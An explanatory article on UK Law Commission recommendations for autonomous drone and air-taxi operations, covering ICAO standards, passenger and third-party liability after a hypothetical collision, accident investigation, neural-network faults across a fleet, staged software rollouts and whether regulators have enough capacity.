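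According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, more respondents to the Law Commission's consultation supported a limit on the number of aircraft per remote pilot than opposed one, though most did not suggest a number. The Law Commission thought a number in legislation would be arbitrary and left the CAA to decide case by case. That is reasonable, since workload may depend more on how often problems occur than on fleet size, but the CAA should publish the limits it sets and its reasons.

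The Law Commission also wants operators to have procedures only for reasonably foreseeable emergencies, as they do today. A supervisor with few ways to improvise would have to handle any other emergency.

Other recommendations deal more directly with the empty cockpit. Passengers would be able to contact a crew member throughout the flight. Hijacking, which is now an offence only if the hijacker is on board, would also cover seizing control by hacking the aircraft or threatening control-room staff.

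### Pilotless flight under international law

Governments anticipated pilotless aircraft in 1944, when they agreed the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. Article 8 forbids such aircraft to fly over a country without its special authorisation. It also requires each government to control these flights so that they do not endanger other civil aircraft. ICAO applies Article 8 to remotely piloted aircraft too, because their pilots are not on board. An air taxi flying from Dover to Calais with nobody at the controls would therefore need French permission as well as British.

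ICAO's standards for the airworthiness and international operation of remotely piloted aircraft became applicable on 26 November 2026. They include requirements for the certificate an operator needs for international flights. Its standards for remote pilot licences have applied since November 2022. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV* says the operating rules support flights in controlled airspace and at controlled aerodromes.

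The sample flight falls outside these standards partly because it is domestic and carries passengers. ICAO's council president, quoted by Freight News, said the airworthiness standards would help countries certify aircraft for international cargo flights and aerial work, and that future work would deal with passengers. The main airworthiness provisions are for aeroplanes and helicopters, whereas the Law Commission's papers define a VTOL aircraft as neither. Unmanned Airspace reported that ICAO was also still finalising provisions on detect and avoid, control links and air traffic integration.

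The Law Commission recommended no change to UK certification law, partly because it expects the UK to adopt the ICAO airworthiness standards. For a pilotless air taxi, the CAA would have to write many of the standards that ICAO has left for later.

### Who pays after a collision

Suppose the air taxi never detects the light aeroplane and the two collide. The aeroplane crashes in a field, killing its pilot. The air taxi comes down hard in a street, injuring all four passengers and a pedestrian.

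Passengers would claim from the operator. Under the Montreal Convention, which UK law also applies to domestic flights, an airline must pay for death or bodily injury in an accident on board. The Law Commission sees nothing in the convention that requires a pilot. Liability is strict up to a fixed limit, so passengers do not have to prove fault. In early 2024 the limit was 128,821 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or just under £140,000. ICAO raised it to 151,880 that December, roughly £160,000. The operator must also make an advance payment for immediate needs within 15 days of identifying who is entitled to compensation.

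Above the limit, the operator can avoid paying if it proves that it and its staff were not negligent, or that a third party was solely to blame. (The 2024 consultation paper describes the second defence as fault by the claimant, but Article 21 of the convention refers to a third party.) When a pilot makes a careless mistake, the first defence fails because the pilot works for the airline. An operator that maintained its air taxi properly and ran approved software might succeed with that defence. A passenger with £1 million in losses could then collect about £160,000 from the operator and have to pursue the manufacturer for the other £840,000.

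The Law Commission concluded that the strict liability rules will still work for uncrewed aircraft. This is convincing for claims below the limit but less so for serious injuries. Some respondents feared that the guaranteed amount might be too low, and the Law Commission urged the government to raise the matter with ICAO. A passenger who developed a psychiatric illness without being physically injured would probably receive nothing under the convention.

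The pedestrian has a stronger claim, because section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes the aircraft's owner, or a company that leases it long term, strictly liable for damage on the ground, with no upper limit. The light aeroplane pilot's family has the hardest claim, because he was neither a passenger nor on the ground. They would normally have to prove negligence, and the operator and manufacturer hold most of the evidence.

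Any of these victims could also consider suing the manufacturer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, meaning those less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is uncertain whether software supplied without a physical product counts as a product. A manufacturer can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time would not have let it discover the defect, which could be a powerful defence for a neural network that passed every accepted test. The Law Commission left these questions to a wider review of product liability that it began in 2025.

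In the Law Commission's collected responses, the International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, called for a clear division of liability between operators, manufacturers, software developers and traffic services. It warned that uncertainty would lead to more lawsuits and higher premiums. It also asked for access to flight data, similar to the data access that Britain's 2024 law on automated vehicles provides for self-driving cars.

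The association was cautious about new EU rules that sometimes let courts presume a defect caused the damage, because an unbalanced burden of proof could deter investment. But the pilot's family would need that kind of presumption. The association's alternative, making manufacturers disclose more evidence, would help the family only if they could afford experts to interpret it.

The Lloyd's Market Association supported strict liability for operators of uncrewed aircraft, but thought traffic services should be liable only if they were at fault. It opposed detailed legal requirements for insurance cover because they might discourage insurers from entering the market. The Law Commission has asked the government to consider access to data and the risks of one person supervising several aircraft in its planned insurance review.

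### What investigators need

Anyone involved who knows of the collision must notify the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) without delay. For the sample flight, that includes the supervisor, the operator and the manufacturer. Less serious events, such as a near miss, must be reported to the CAA within 72 hours, and the company involved must then analyse what happened.

This system depends on people noticing problems and being willing to report them. The CAA encourages reports through a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes. Software reports only what its designers programmed it to report. If the air taxi passed 50 metres from an aeroplane without detecting it, the operator might learn of it only from the other pilot. The Law Commission therefore recommends mandatory flight data recorders for autonomous drones and VTOL aircraft.

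After the collision, the AAIB would need the aircraft's raw sensor data and logs, including the monitor's calculations and the state of the radio link. It would also need the supervisor's screen and voice recordings, ground radar data, and the exact version of the network in use. Several companies would hold these records, so each would have to suspend automatic deletion immediately.

Investigators could then run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the network. If the network misses the aeroplane again, they would search the training data for similar aeroplanes in similar light and check whether the conditions were inside the operational design domain. If it detects the aeroplane, they would check whether a processor was overloaded in flight or the result reached the flight controls too late.

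The AAIB investigates to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame or liability. Even so, the manufacturer has a strong interest in the result and may be the only company that fully understands its network. The AAIB should be able to run the network itself, or hire independent specialists who can.

### One fault in a thousand aircraft

A pilot's mistake usually affects one flight, but a fault in a neural network is present in every air taxi that runs the same version. Evening haze could expose it in several aircraft at once.

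In November 2025, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data on A320-family aircraft, after one had pitched down without a command from its pilots the month before. About 6,000 aircraft needed a correction before carrying passengers again. Most only had to return to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Developers of machine-learned functions should likewise keep the previous approved version ready to reinstall, though this would not help if both versions had the fault.

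The CAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that requires a repair, restricts flights or grounds every aircraft of a type. Deciding when to use this power is hard. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Britain closed its airspace to it on 12 March, and the FAA acted on 13 March. A narrower order, such as a ban on flying in haze, would cost the operator less but would be safe only if investigators were confident of the cause.

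An immediate grounding also creates a traffic problem. If 1,000 air taxis each fly 2,000 hours a year, about 230 are in the air at any time on average, and more at rush hour. They cannot all land at once on a few dozen pads. The International Underwriting Association asked for fail-safes that let aircraft land safely after a system failure, whether from an attack or a technical fault. The operator would also need a plan that assigns each aircraft a pad and a place in the landing order before its battery runs low.

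### Before a corrected model flies

Retraining a detect-and-avoid network would almost certainly count as a major design change, which needs approval before installation. Retraining can alter thousands of weights, so a network that now detects the missed aeroplane might have become worse at detecting gliders. The manufacturer would have to repeat the old tests and add new ones with images not used in the retraining.

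If the safety target still allowed one failure in 100,000 encounters, the manufacturer would again need to run about 300,000 simulated encounters without a failure. At two minutes of computing each, these would take 10,000 hours on one computer, or ten hours on 1,000 computers. The simulation could therefore be repeated quickly, but collecting real images of small aeroplanes in evening haze could take months.

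Requiring every aircraft to broadcast its position would be simpler. But the British Gliding Association told the Law Commission that changes in the law should not create extra duties for crewed aircraft, particularly in uncontrolled airspace. Glider pilots could reasonably object to paying for equipment to accommodate air taxis. If the government agrees with them, the corrected network will have to reliably detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

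The operator should then install the new version in stages. Suppose it contains a mistake that causes a dangerous failure once every 1,000 flight hours:

| Aircraft with the update | Hours flown per day | Average time to the first failure | Further failures expected if stopping takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 5,500 | 4 hours | 5 or 6 |
| 10 | About 55 | 18 days | 0.05 |

Ten aircraft would take much longer to reveal the mistake but would cause far less harm before the operator stopped them. They would need 55 failure-free days to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below one in 1,000 hours. The rest of the fleet would have to stay grounded or restricted during that time, and rarer mistakes would still remain.

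The operator also has to watch for gradual changes that take flights outside the tested conditions. Suppose the landing network normally disagrees with the satellite position on an average of one landing in 500. Five or more disagreements in 500 landings at one pad would happen by chance only about four times in 1,000, so the operator should stop using the pad and look for a cause, such as fresh paint. If the operator made this check at 100 pads every week, it would get a false alarm about every three weeks.

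Aeroplanes that the aircraft fails to detect are harder to count because it has no record of them. The operator could look for them by comparing its flight records with ground radar data and with GPS tracks that other pilots agree to share.

### Can regulators do this work?

The Law Commission leaves many of the hardest decisions to the CAA, including how many aircraft one person may supervise, what training that person needs, what an operator must do to be certified, and which rules of the air apply to each uncrewed operation. None of the Commission's 38 recommendations covers the CAA's staffing or technical skills, which were not part of the review. The CAA is still working out its approach to AI, with initial guidance due in early 2027.

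A regulator also has to act on the data it collects. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. The FAA had access to this information but restricted the helicopter route only after the collision. A fleet of air taxis would produce far more data, so regulators need analysts and agreed thresholds for action as well as recorders.

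Oversight also needs to be independent of the manufacturer. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had not passed on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Neural networks could make a regulator even more dependent on the manufacturer, because few people outside the company would understand the system.

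The CAA gets most of its income from charges on the companies it regulates, and the government also wants it to support innovation and growth. This does not prove that it would be lenient with an air taxi company. In its consultation response, the CAA said it rarely if ever uses its penalties against air traffic providers, because it has other ways to enforce safety. Avoiding penalties encourages honest reporting, but outsiders cannot judge how well this approach works unless the CAA publishes the problems it finds and how long companies take to fix them.

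Britain separates the regulator, the CAA, from the accident investigator, the AAIB. The AAIB can criticise the CAA's approval of a network and recommend changes, but it cannot order the CAA to make them. The government's interim response to the Law Commission was due by 20 November 2026, and its full response is due by 20 May 2027. Even if the government accepts every recommendation, it will have to decide how to pay for the specialists who would examine a retrained network before it flies.
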